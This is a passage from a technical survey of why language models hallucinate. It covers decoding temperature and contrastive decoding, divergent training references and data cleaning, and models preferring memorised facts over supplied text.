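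Arithmetic shows why decoding has a limited effect. Suppose that the model with the three birth years is calibrated, so that answers to which it gives a probability of 0.40 are right 40 percent of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the first year and is wrong 60 percent of the time. Plain sampling picks each year as often as that year is right, so its error rate is

$$1-(0.40^2+0.35^2+0.25^2)=0.655$$

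or 65.5 percent. A temperature of 0.5 gives 64.5 percent, and nucleus sampling with *p* at 0.7 gives 62.3 percent. The choice of method therefore makes a difference of at most 5.5 points, and the model is wrong more often than not in every case.

More generally, if the top answer has probability *m*, a calibrated model is wrong with probability 1 − *m* under greedy decoding. Under plain sampling, its error rate is at most 1 − *m*² = (1 − *m*)(1 + *m*), so sampling can at most double the error. The error nearly doubles when the model is nearly certain. With two candidates at 0.95 and 0.05, greedy decoding is wrong 5 percent of the time and sampling 9.5 percent. If the model has no information and gives all 365 birthdays the same probability, both methods are wrong 99.7 percent of the time. Lee's results roughly fit this pattern, although they come from long texts and nobody established that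 the models were calibrated. Nucleus sampling multiplied the error rate by 1.3 in the smallest model and by 1.6 in the largest, which presumably stored more of the facts.

Neither method abstains in this example. "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens, and the program can output it only if the model gives it some probability. If the program declined to answer whenever the top probability was below one half, it would avoid every false statement here, but it would also lose the 40 percent of greedy answers that are right.

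### Loops or inventions

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) treats repetition, degenerate text and hallucination as alternative "fallback behaviors" of a model that has run out of knowledge. Degenerate text follows a repetitive pattern without being an exact copy. To produce these behaviors, the researchers asked for more facts than exist. One prompt began a list of the "25 colors" in the Olympic rings, which have five. The researchers classified each item in the model's answer as correct, repeated or hallucinated.

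Small Pythia models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones gave more correct answers but also invented more. Longer pretraining and instruction tuning had similar effects. When asked about a fictitious person, models with under a billion parameters hallucinated about 15 percent of the items they listed, larger ones hallucinated over 30 percent, and no Pythia model abstained. Within a list, the model usually gave correct items first, then invented ones, then repetitions.

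In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, raising the temperature reduced repetition but produced more hallucinations and fewer correct facts. The same happened in the other models and with nucleus sampling. Ivgi and colleagues explain the loss of correct facts by noting that sampling can miss the most likely token. If the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, but sampling misses it almost half the time.

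The forced list exaggerates the trade-off. Once a model has named all five colours, any further item must be a repetition or an invention, so fewer repetitions mean more inventions unless the model stops. Ivgi and colleagues therefore also ran the prompts without the number 25. As the Pythia models got larger, average repetitions still fell, from 16.4 to 9.7, while hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Asking for only facts the model was sure of did not reliably help, and nearly all the instruction-tuned models hallucinated more. But Llama 3 70B, one of the strongest models in the study, often stopped early or changed the subject, so even in 2024, not all models tended to invent items rather than stop.

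### Temperature in newer models

Later work confirms the finding about loops but not the rise in hallucination. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), a paper from the software company Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The models answered questions about supplied documents, including trick questions about people or things the documents never mention. With very long documents, temperature 0 again led to loops. The model GLM 4.7 failed to stop in 2.59 percent of its answers at temperature 0 and 0.05 percent at temperature 1.

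Temperature had little effect on accuracy. With the shortest documents, a model's accuracy typically differed by about 2 percentage points between its best and worst temperatures. Roig also concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, but the count behind this conclusion slightly favours temperature 0. One of the higher temperatures gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, or 53 percent. If temperature made no difference, this would happen about 75 percent of the time, because three of the four settings are above 0. The choice of model mattered far more than temperature, since the models' lowest fabrication rates on the shortest documents ranged from 1 to 78 percent.

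Results are similar when models answer questions without documents. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked four recent open-weight models 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which reputable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. They ran each model at temperatures 0 and 1, with everything else the same. An answer failed if it contained a wrong value or none of the accepted ones.

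| Model | Failed answers, temperature 0 | Failed answers, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30.4% | 29.5% |

The largest change is 1.4 points, and Gemma did slightly better at the higher temperature. Some failures are abstentions, which the prompt allowed, so these figures don't measure only false statements.

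Some studies do find that temperature matters. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy fell as temperature rose in every model tested, and that small Llama models lost over 60 percent of their accuracy in some cases. But the study tested each model only on questions it had already answered correctly, so accuracy could hardly have risen. *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025) also reports that Llama-3.1-8B described molecules less factually at higher temperatures. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores for similarity to the correct answer changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 between temperatures 0 and 1, while the older Falcon-7B's score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. Small and old models seem the most sensitive, possibly because stronger models concentrate their probability on a single answer,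 right or wrong, so temperature has little effect on what they say.

### Contrastive decoding

Other methods try to correct the model's ranking of tokens instead of only limiting randomness. Contrastive decoding compares two predictions and favours tokens that gain probability from one to the other. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives a general form for the score of a token *w*:

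$$s(w)=a\log p_+(w)-b\log p_-(w)$$

Here *p₊* is the preferred prediction, *p₋* is the one to contrast it with, and *a* and *b* are weights. In DoLa, a well-known version, *p₊* comes from the network's final layer and *p₋* from an earlier one, on the theory that facts enter the prediction in later layers. Suppose the final layer gives 1931 a probability of 0.40 and 1934 a probability of 0.35, while an earlier layer gives them 0.40 and 0.10. With equal weights, the method picks 1934, because its probability rises 3.5-fold between the two layers while 1931's stays the same. To avoid promoting absurd tokens, such methods usually consider only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

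The early results for DoLa came from the first Llama models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (*Steering off Course*, 2025) tested it on ten models, using multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. With the best settings for each model, Llama 1 7B improved from 26 to 32 percent correct, but Llama 3 70B stayed at 35 percent and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44 to 39. This is apparently because right and wrong answers gain probability at the same layer, so an earlier layer doesn't help separate them. Yu, Lee and colleagues (*PruneCD*, 2025) agree that the early layers carry little useful signal. They instead contrast the model with a copy that lacks some layers, and report consistent gains in factuality.

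A decoding method can raise the share of answers that are both true and informative while also making more answers false. In results that Huang reviews, DoLa raised that share from 31.7 to 49.1 percent for a 33-billion-parameter Llama. The share of answers that were informative rose from 69.0 to 92.4 percent, but the share that were true fell from 62.5 to 56.4 percent.

For models that describe images, *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) attributes nearly all the benefit of contrastive decoding to side effects, especially that its rule excluding improbable tokens makes sampling more like greedy decoding. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for free-form descriptions and recommends comparing any new method with greedy decoding first.

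A decoding method can also be built to abstain. Huang describes a method that combines token scores from three prompts: one relies on the model's memory, another contains a source passage, and the third tells the model to abstain. The abstaining prompt gets more weight when confidence in the other two is low. This adds the option to abstain, which was missing from the birth-year example, but it works only if the model's confidence is a good indicator of whether it has the answer.

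### How much decoding explains

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so comparing it with sampling shows roughly how much hallucination random picks cause. In Lee's largest base model, greedy decoding cut the entity error rate from 33.3 to 20.9 percent, a drop of more than a third. In the recent models that Pan and Roig tested, changing the temperature usually changed the results by no more than a couple of points. Decoding is therefore a real but minor cause of hallucination in current models. Most of their false statements remain under greedy decoding, so the main causes are the probabilities that training produced and the lack of a reliable way to abstain.

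## Do flawed reference texts teach models to invent?

If hallucination comes from the probabilities a model learned in training, the training text is an obvious possible cause, especially where reference texts contain facts that their sources lack. Researchers call this mismatch "divergence."

Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, give an example from WIKIBIO, a dataset that pairs Wikipedia fact boxes with opening sentences. The box for Michael Dahlquist lists his birth, his death and his occupation, drummer. The paired sentence says he was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. This is true, but nobody could infer the band's name from the box. Whoever wrote the sentence was introducing Dahlquist to readers rather than describing the box, and a program later paired the two.

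News headlines diverge in the same way. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) quotes a news sentence about Microsoft unveiling its first new operating system in five years. The paired headline adds that businesses can get the upgrade on Thursday, a day that isn't in the sentence.

### Why training rewards the extra detail

Suppose that 60 percent of the references for musicians name a band that the box lacks, and the other 40 percent stop after the occupation. If the model gives a probability *q* to continuing with a band, its average penalty for this choice is

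$$-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when *q* is 0.6. A model that never named a band would have a *q* of 0 and an infinite penalty the first time a reference named one. Maximum-likelihood training therefore pushes the model to name a band 60 percent of the time, although it never has the information.

The model cannot learn from training which band to name. If the box leaves 200 bands equally plausible, the penalty is lowest when each gets an equal share of the probability. Sampled sentences would then name a band 60 percent of the time, and 99.5 percent of those bands would be wrong. Greedy decoding is worse here because it always names a band, since continuing after "drummer" has a probability of 0.6 and stopping has a probability of 0.4. A search for the most probable whole sentence would stop after "drummer", because that sentence has a probability of 0.4 and each sentence with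 a band has only 0.003.

This mechanism fits both the defect view and the alignment view. A model that adds a band does what it was trained to do, so the invention is an alignment failure in the weak sense.

### Unsupported detail in references and in model output

Dhingra and colleagues measured divergence in WIKIBIO by asking three crowd workers about each pair and taking the majority answer. By this measure, 62 percent of sentences went beyond their box. The figure is approximate because the workers often disagreed about what one can reasonably infer from a box (their agreement was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

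Divergence also distorts the scores that developers use to choose between models. A sentence placing Dahlquist in the Grateful Dead got a higher BLEU score (0.79) than one correctly calling him a drummer from Seattle, Washington (0.73), because the false sentence shares more wording with the reference. PARENT, a measure that Dhingra and colleagues designed to compare sentences with the infobox as well as the reference, gave the false sentence 0.76 and the correct one 0.84.

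Maynez and colleagues compared reference summaries with model output using XSum, a set of 226,711 BBC articles. Each reference summary is the sentence the journalist wrote to introduce the article, so it often contains facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. The BBC's own summary of the Zac Goldsmith article, for instance, also supplied the year 2016. Three trained annotators marked unsupported words in summaries of 500 articles. The table gives the share of summaries in which all three marked at least one word in common.

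| Writer of the summary | Misrepresents the article | Adds to the article | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| PtGen, which can copy words from the article | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S, pretrained on other text | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |

The models added material about as often as the journalists did, but their additions were rarely true. When the annotators checked the models' unsupported summaries against Wikipedia and Google, they unanimously judged only 3 to 11 percent of them true, depending on the model. They did not check the journalists' summaries, which Maynez and colleagues presumed to be factual. This is what we would expect from the band example, where models learn to add detail but don't learn the facts to add. The references explain less about the first column,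 where models misrepresented the article more than twice as often as journalists did.

*FEQA* (2020) found that summarisers were much more faithful when trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose summaries stay close to the article's wording, than when trained on XSum. But copying wording is also easier, so the cleaner references may not fully explain the difference.

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, asked whether the data or the models cause hallucination. They studied three collections of conversations in which people had a passage of text to draw on. Two linguists judged 200 human replies from each collection, counting a reply as hallucinated if any part of it went beyond the passage, even if it was true. Over half of the hallucinated content consisted of opinions, feelings and personal experiences. The researchers then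 fine-tuned three models on each collection, and the same linguists judged 200 replies from each.

| Writer of the reply | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Dziri and colleagues conclude that models amplify the hallucination in their data. With 200 replies per group, a difference of less than about 9 points could be due to chance, so the evidence is clear for GPT-2 and for DoHA on TopicalChat, but weak for the other increases. CTRL, which was built to favour objective and supported content, hallucinated much less than people did on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 42 percent of its replies were uncooperative, mostly because it copied chunks of the passage without responding to the other speaker.

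A model that matched its training data exactly would hallucinate as often as the people who wrote that data, so flawed data alone cannot explain GPT-2's extra 15 to 19 points. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 20 percent of people's replies had no support in the passage, compared with 66 percent of GPT-2's, which suggests that the model often did not use the passage. The researchers proposed exposure bias, random sampling and patterns learned in internet pretraining as possible reasons, but did not test them.

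### What cleaning the references achieved

The largest improvement from cleaning appears in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019). The dataset matches lists of a restaurant's attributes with sentences written by crowd workers. One list placed a coffee shop called Cotto by the riverside, but a worker wrote that it was in the city centre. The researchers corrected the lists with a pattern-matching script and left the sentences unchanged. The table shows errors by a system called TGen as a percentage of all attributes in the original test set.

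| Training data | Added | Missing | Wrong value | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14% | 4.11% | 0.03% | 4.27% |
| Only additions corrected | 0.04% | 3.04% | 0.00% | 3.09% |
| Only omissions corrected | 0.06% | 0.44% | 0.03% | 0.53% |
| Both corrected | 0.10% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.12% |

Full cleaning cut TGen's errors by 97 percent, but nearly all of these errors were omissions. TGen's output had contained almost no invented content before cleaning, so the experiment is good evidence that mismatched data causes errors but doesn't show much about hallucination. A second system, SC-LSTM, barely improved, and its rate of added attributes rose from 2.79 to 3.85 percent.

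*ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested invention more directly, with over 120,000 training examples. Annotators took a sentence from Wikipedia, highlighted the table cells that supported it, and deleted every phrase the cells did not support. For example, they cut a reference to the sprinter Gabriele Becker's German under-23 title from a sentence about her. The deletions changed 85 percent of the sentences and shortened the average sentence from 26.6 to 15.9 tokens.

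Judges then rated 500 outputs from each of two versions of BERT-to-BERT, a strong model at the time. They found 93.6 percent of the cleaned references faithful, but only 76.2 and 73.6 percent of the models' sentences. For a table about the 1939 Currie Cup, a rugby competition, the reference stated that Western Province lost 17–6 to Transvaal. The model wrote that this was the first Currie Cup and that Western Province won 17–6. The models also did worse on tables with column headings absent from the training data, where only 66.6 percent of the weaker version's sentences were faithful.

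About a quarter of the outputs were therefore unfaithful even after careful cleaning. A model of the same design did about as well on the uncleaned WIKIBIO data, where *Sticking to the Facts* (Tian, Narayan and colleagues, 2019) found 75.0 percent of its outputs faithful. The comparison is loose because ToTTo's tables cover many subjects besides biography, and some require counting or comparing rows. Parikh and colleagues did not train a model on the original sentences, so their results do not show how much the cleaning helped. Some of the remaining errors may also come from the inputs rather than the models. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output* (2024) points out that ToTTo's inputs are often faulty, and earlier work had noticed that annotators did not always highlight the relevant cells.

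Cleaning seems to have helped more in conversation. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) used crowd workers to edit replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. In one example, the original speaker claimed to love surfing when asked "Do you surf?" The edited reply says that a bot cannot surf, then gives a fact about surfing from the passage. Editing raised the share of faithful replies from 20.9 to 94.4 percent, and models trained on the new replies were significantly more faithful, even on the other two collections. The workers also had to admit ignorance where the passage lacked an answer, so the new data not only had fewer inventions but also included examples of abstention.

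### Loss truncation

Editing tens of thousands of replies is expensive. Kang and Hashimoto instead used training loss to find suspect references. They sorted 300 headlines by hand and found that 35 percent needed facts missing from the source. Those headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest, because a model cannot easily predict facts that its source does not contain. Over 80 percent of the headlines with a loss above 40 needed such facts.

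Ordinary training tries hardest to fit exactly these headlines, since the penalty for giving a reference too little probability has no upper limit. A more robust measure of fit is the total variation distance (TV). It is 0 if even the best classifier cannot tell the model's text from human text, and 1 if the classifier can always tell. A few bad references can change it only slightly, but it is hard to minimise directly. Kang and Hashimoto proved that a program can drop a fraction *c* of the data, use the ordinary loss on the rest, and still limit this distance:

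$$\mathrm{TV}^2\le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\hat p)+2c+c^2$$

Here *p_t* is the distribution of the references that remain and *p̂* is the model's distribution. KL is the gap between the model's average loss on those references and the lowest possible loss. Suppose a model fits 90 percent of the references perfectly and gives the other 10 percent, which are flawed, a probability of zero. Its ordinary loss is infinite, although its true distance is 0.1. Dropping the flawed references brings the KL term to zero, and the upper bound on the distance is then 0.46.

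The program first trains on all the data, because losses mean little at the start. It then tracks recent losses and skips examples whose losses are in the highest fraction *c*. For headlines, *c* was 0.6, so the program skipped about 60% of the examples, including many with no unsupported facts.

Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Human headlines averaged 3.63, beam search after ordinary training 3.51, and plain sampling 2.96. Loss truncation averaged 3.79, but only with an extra step that generated many headlines and chose from the 10% with the lowest loss. The workers did not rate truncation without this step, so the gain cannot be attributed to truncation alone. The extra step also made the headlines much less varied. About a third of the human headlines contained unsupported facts, which helps explain why loss truncation scored above them.

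### Confident decoding

Most WIKIBIO references contain something unsupported, so dropping whole examples is impractical. Tian and colleagues instead tried to drop only the unsupported words. In one of their examples, the box for Frank Lino gives his birth date and birthplace and has a photo caption mentioning FBI surveillance. The reference calls him a member of the Bonanno crime family who became an informant. An ordinary model called him a "criminal defense attorney", apparently because the phrase is fluent and loosely related to the FBI.

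Their method gives each word *y_t* a confidence score:

$$C_t=A_t+(1-A_t)\,P_B(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

*A_t* measures how much the network draws on the source when it predicts the word. *P_B* is the word's probability under a second language model, which learns stock phrasing and little about particular people. In a made-up example, "born" has an *A_t* of 0.3 and a *P_B* of 0.9, which gives a confidence of 0.93. "Attorney" has the same *A_t* but a *P_B* of 0.01, so its confidence is 0.31. A name copied from the source would have high confidence because its *A_t* would be high.

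Despite its name, confident decoding mostly changes training. The program samples words from each reference, favouring those with high confidence, and trains the model on that sample. Confidence can also affect word choice during generation. Judges rated 500 outputs per system and found 86.8 percent faithful with confident decoding, up from 79.6 percent for the best ordinary model. The average sentence shrank from 19.1 to 17.0 words, and the sentences covered slightly less of the box. For Lino, the new model gave his birth details and ended with "is an American", which is faithful but gives little information.

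The scores are also relevant to the strong sense of alignment failure, which requires that the model could detect when to leave a detail out. *A_t* was typically between 0.6 and 0.9 for words with support in the source, and between 0.2 and 0.5 for stock phrasing and invented words. *A_t* and *P_B* together often separated invented words from the rest. But Tian and colleagues redesigned the network to make this measurable, so an ordinary model may not have as clear a signal.

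### Filtering since 2025

Data cleaning is still a standard recommendation. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists noisy data as a common cause of hallucination and filtering as a remedy. For models that describe images, *OVFact* (2025) removes training captions that mention things absent from the picture. Models trained on the remaining captions made fewer unsupported claims without becoming less descriptive.

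For models that answer from memory, removing false text is not enough. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The training text came either from Wikipedia or from the model itself. The researchers split the model's own text into single claims and kept either those that Wikipedia supported or those that a probe, a small classifier reading the model's internal activity, predicted to be true. The table gives the share of claims in Mistral 7B's new biographies that Wikipedia supported.

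| Training text | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% |
| The model's own text, filtered by Wikipedia | 69.5% |
| The model's own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% |

The text filtered by the probe was less accurate than Wikipedia, yet models trained on it wrote more accurate biographies than models trained on Wikipedia. Training on Wikipedia made two of the models worse at plot summaries, and the share of Llama 2's claims that were supported fell from 47.4 to 25.8 percent. Part of the improvement over models with no further training comes from brevity, since Mistral's biographies shrank from about 63 claims to about 10. But the other conditions used equal amounts of training text, and their biographies were about equally long. The probe depended partly on Wikipedia, because it learned from labels based on articles about other people.

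These results extend the idea of divergence from the source text to the model's parametric knowledge. A true sentence about an obscure person can go beyond what the model has stored, just as Silkworm goes beyond Dahlquist's box, and training on it may teach the model to state facts it lacks. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) therefore removes fine-tuning examples that are unfamiliar to the model, even if experts wrote them. An answer that is clean training data for one model may teach another to invent.

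*PretrainRL* (2026) goes further and argues that the underlying cause of factual hallucination is next-token prediction, not noisy data. Next-token prediction makes a model fit the distribution of its corpus, including the imbalance between common and rare facts. The paper warns that changing the corpus can introduce new biases, and proposes adding reinforcement learning during pretraining instead. This is close to the alignment view, since the remedy is a different objective. The experiments on references support a more limited version of the argument. Noisy data does teach models to add unsupported detail, but models trained on ToTTo still invented details after annotators had removed most of the noise.

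## Why do models prefer memorised facts to the text in front of them?

Mismatched references teach a model to add information that isn't in its source. A model can also contradict its source because its weights hold a different answer. Researchers call this disagreement a knowledge conflict, and they usually create one by editing a passage so that it contradicts the memorised answer.

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) uses the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" The original passage describes gates in the clouds guarded by Saint Peter. The edited passage changes only the name, to that of the fashion designer Mary Quant. If a model reads the edited passage and answers "Saint Peter", its answer is factual but unfaithful. The name must come from parametric knowledge, since the passage no longer contains it.

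### The memorisation ratio

Longpre and colleagues made such edits with a program that found questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with another of the same type. They then tested T5, a Google model that they had fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage.

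If *p_o* is the share of answers that keep the original entity and *p_s* is the share that follow the edited passage, the memorisation ratio is

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Suppose 20 of 100 answers keep the original entity, 50 follow the edit and 30 do neither. The ratio is 20/70, or about 29 percent, because it leaves out the 30 other answers. Such answers were common in the experiment. For example, when a passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird", which is neither the passage's answer nor the correct one, "The Crazy Chicken".

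The ratio was 29.5 percent on questions from the training set, 27.1 percent on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and only 1.5 percent on new questions with new answers. The memorised answers therefore seem to have come mainly from fine-tuning, not from general knowledge learned in pretraining.

The ratio on familiar answers rose with model size, from under 15 percent at 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent at 11 billion. But a low ratio does not prove that a small model prefers the passage to a memorised answer. Longpre and colleagues selected questions that the model could answer when given the passage, so a small model may never have memorised the answer.

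Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, checked for this. They gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and also asked for each fact without the false statement. Larger models again tended to favour memory (the rank correlation with size was 0.53, where 1 is perfect). But the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book they were asked about, even without a false statement, so they had no memorised answer for the false statement to override.

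### Why training favours memory

In ordinary training, the passage and the memorised answer usually agree, so the training loss is the same whether the model reads the right answer or recalls it. When a search program supplies a passage without the answer, only recall can lower the loss. The target text then contains information missing from the input, as when a biography names a band that its fact box omits.

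Longpre and colleagues found the pattern this account predicts. The memorisation ratio rose when they trained models on lower-ranked search results, which contain the answer less often, and fell when they trained them on passages that always contained the answer.

They also added edited passages to the training set, with the substituted entity as the correct answer. These additions were about a quarter the size of the original set. The table shows the effect on the memorisation ratio and on accuracy with unedited passages. NewsQA is a set of questions about news articles that the model had not trained on.

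| Test questions | Ratio before | Ratio after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the training set | 29.5% | 2.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| New, with familiar answers | 27.1% | 1.9% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| New, with new answers | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% | 0.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% |

Accuracy fell only on the training questions, where memorised answers had been an advantage. Changing the data while keeping the same objective almost eliminated the preference for memorised facts, which is some of the best evidence for the defect view. But the edited examples reward the model for agreeing with any passage, true or false.

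### Unfaithful but true

Memorised facts can also add to a source without contradicting it. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) describes a BBC article that refers to Juncker only as "Mr Juncker". Facebook's BART model called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" in its summary. His title and first name are not in the article, but they are correct and help the reader.

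Such additions were common. The researchers and three graduate students checked 2,838 entities in 800 of BART's summaries of XSum articles. Of these entities, 15.5 percent were unsupported but true, and 14.8 percent were unsupported and either false or impossible to verify, so about half of the added entities were true. Maynez and colleagues found a much lower share, but they tested older models and judged whole summaries, in which one wrong detail makes the summary false.

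Much of this knowledge apparently came from fine-tuning, as in Longpre's experiment. Cao and colleagues compared a model trained on XSum with one trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and for many of the true additions, only the XSum model gave the entity a high probability.

They also built a classifier to separate true additions from false ones. It uses the probability of an entity *e* given only the rest of the summary *c*, and its probability given both *c* and the article *S*.

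$$p_{\text{prior}}=P(e\mid c),\qquad p_{\text{post}}=P(e\mid c,S)$$

False additions tended to have low values for both, while true ones usually had a high second value. The classifier judged factuality correctly for 91 percent of entities, compared with 81 percent for checking only whether the entity appeared in the article. Cao and colleagues then used the classifier to penalise false entities during training. As measured by the same classifier, the share of true entities rose from 82.8 to 90.1 percent, and the share of true but unsupported ones rose from 21.4 to 24.0 percent. Rewarding factuality can therefore make a model less faithful in this respect.

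### How often newer models follow the text

Many current systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Models follow some passages more readily than others. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts Longpre's findings with those of a later study, in which models followed fluent false passages 96 percent of the time, and attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. Fouilhé and colleagues found that all 31 models were more likely to follow a false statement when it was presented in a coherent passage of about 120 tokens than in a single sentence. Supplying many passages also seems to reduce reliance on memorised facts. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), memorisation was 2 to 15 percent after the researchers altered all the evidence.

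In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured the problem in systems that cite their sources by replacing a number, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. Among answers that gave one of the two values, the share with the original value rose from 1.2 percent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3 percent for the largest they tested, which has about 15 billion parameters. It was 15.7 percent for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, so size was not the only factor. Even when a mid-sized Qwen model could produce the original value without any passages, it followed the edited text in 191 of 220 cases.

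An early version of this experiment gave rates about twice as high, because the researchers had edited the passages but not their titles. The title "2016 Summer Olympics" could still appear above a text that now gave the year as 2029. Abbas and colleagues warn that other substitution experiments may have the same flaw, which would make models seem to rely on memory more than they do.

When the four larger models answered from memory, 89 to 100 percent of their answers still cited a passage that now gave a different value. A reader would wrongly conclude that the answer came from that passage.

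Edited passages are artificial, so *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) used 225 facts that had changed after the models' training. For example, PayPal replaced its chief executive, Alex Chriss, with Enrique Lores in March 2026. In August, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, answered that Chriss still held the job. It had run one search and opened none of the 18 results.

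Outdated answers were uncommon. Across all the tasks, answers were out of date 6.4 percent of the time when the model opened no page, and 1.3 percent when it cited a page it had opened. With a fixed set of search results, Luna answered 91.8 percent of open questions correctly, and six configurations of open-weight models scored between 85.8 and 95.4 percent. On about 50 sports claims, Gemma 4 31B endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page itself, and never when the researchers put the page in the prompt. Supplying the page reduced Qwen3-8B's errors only from 16 to 8. Gemma therefore made most of its errors because it failed to look up the evidence, while Qwen often gave the old answer even when it had the evidence.

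Walters and colleagues also examined how the answer forms inside three open models. In Qwen3-8B's failures, a footballer's new club ranked above the old one partway through the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. This suggests that the page influenced the model but did not determine its answer. However, the prompt also contained a line naming the old club, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of memory from the effect of that line.

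Models can also make reading errors without falling back on memorised facts. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names and numbers in Wikipedia passages with fictitious ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7 to 92.3 percent, but only about 2 percent of its wrong answers to reasoning questions repeated the original fact. Other models had similar rates. The results show that familiar facts make a text easier to reason about. They are weak evidence about direct conflicts between memory and text, because the fictitious names did little to prompt the models to recall the originals.

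The newest models' main difficulty with long documents is finding the right page. *VELD-QA* (2026) compares giving models only the pages they need with giving them three pages chosen by a search program. GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models lost 1.9 to 4.2 points when the search found every necessary page, and 35 to 39 points when it missed one. The older Gemini 2.5 models lost 20 to 26 points even with every necessary page. In 87 percent of those errors, they cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it.

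The measured size of the effect also depends on which model grades the output. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models write text from lists of facts, some of them deliberately false. With Kimi K3 as the judge, false input lowered the ratings by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which agreed less with human graders, the drop was three to four times larger.

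### When the passage is false

Users do not always want a model to follow the passage. A summary of the edited text about heaven needs to say that Mary Quant guards the gates, but someone who just asks who guards them probably wants Saint Peter. Longpre and colleagues noted that relying on memory could give some protection against misinformation. When they made a passage absurd by replacing a number or date with a name, their model kept the original answer at least 83 percent of the time on familiar questions.

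In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how instructions change this behaviour. They gave each model trivia questions it had already answered correctly without documents, this time with a passage edited to support a false answer. One instruction told the model to treat the documents as the primary source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. The other allowed it to use prior knowledge. The table shows how often models switched to the false answer, averaged over three positions of that answer in the passage.

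| Model | Documents take priority | Prior knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 22.3% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.3% | 26.0% |
| Search-R1 | 49.6% | 41.3% |

Even under the stricter instruction, the strongest models usually did not adopt the false answer. Some of their other responses were hedged or unrelated, so not all of them were answers from memory. Search-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to use a search engine, was the most easily misled of these six. Its training may have taught it to trust documents, but it also differs from the other models in other ways.

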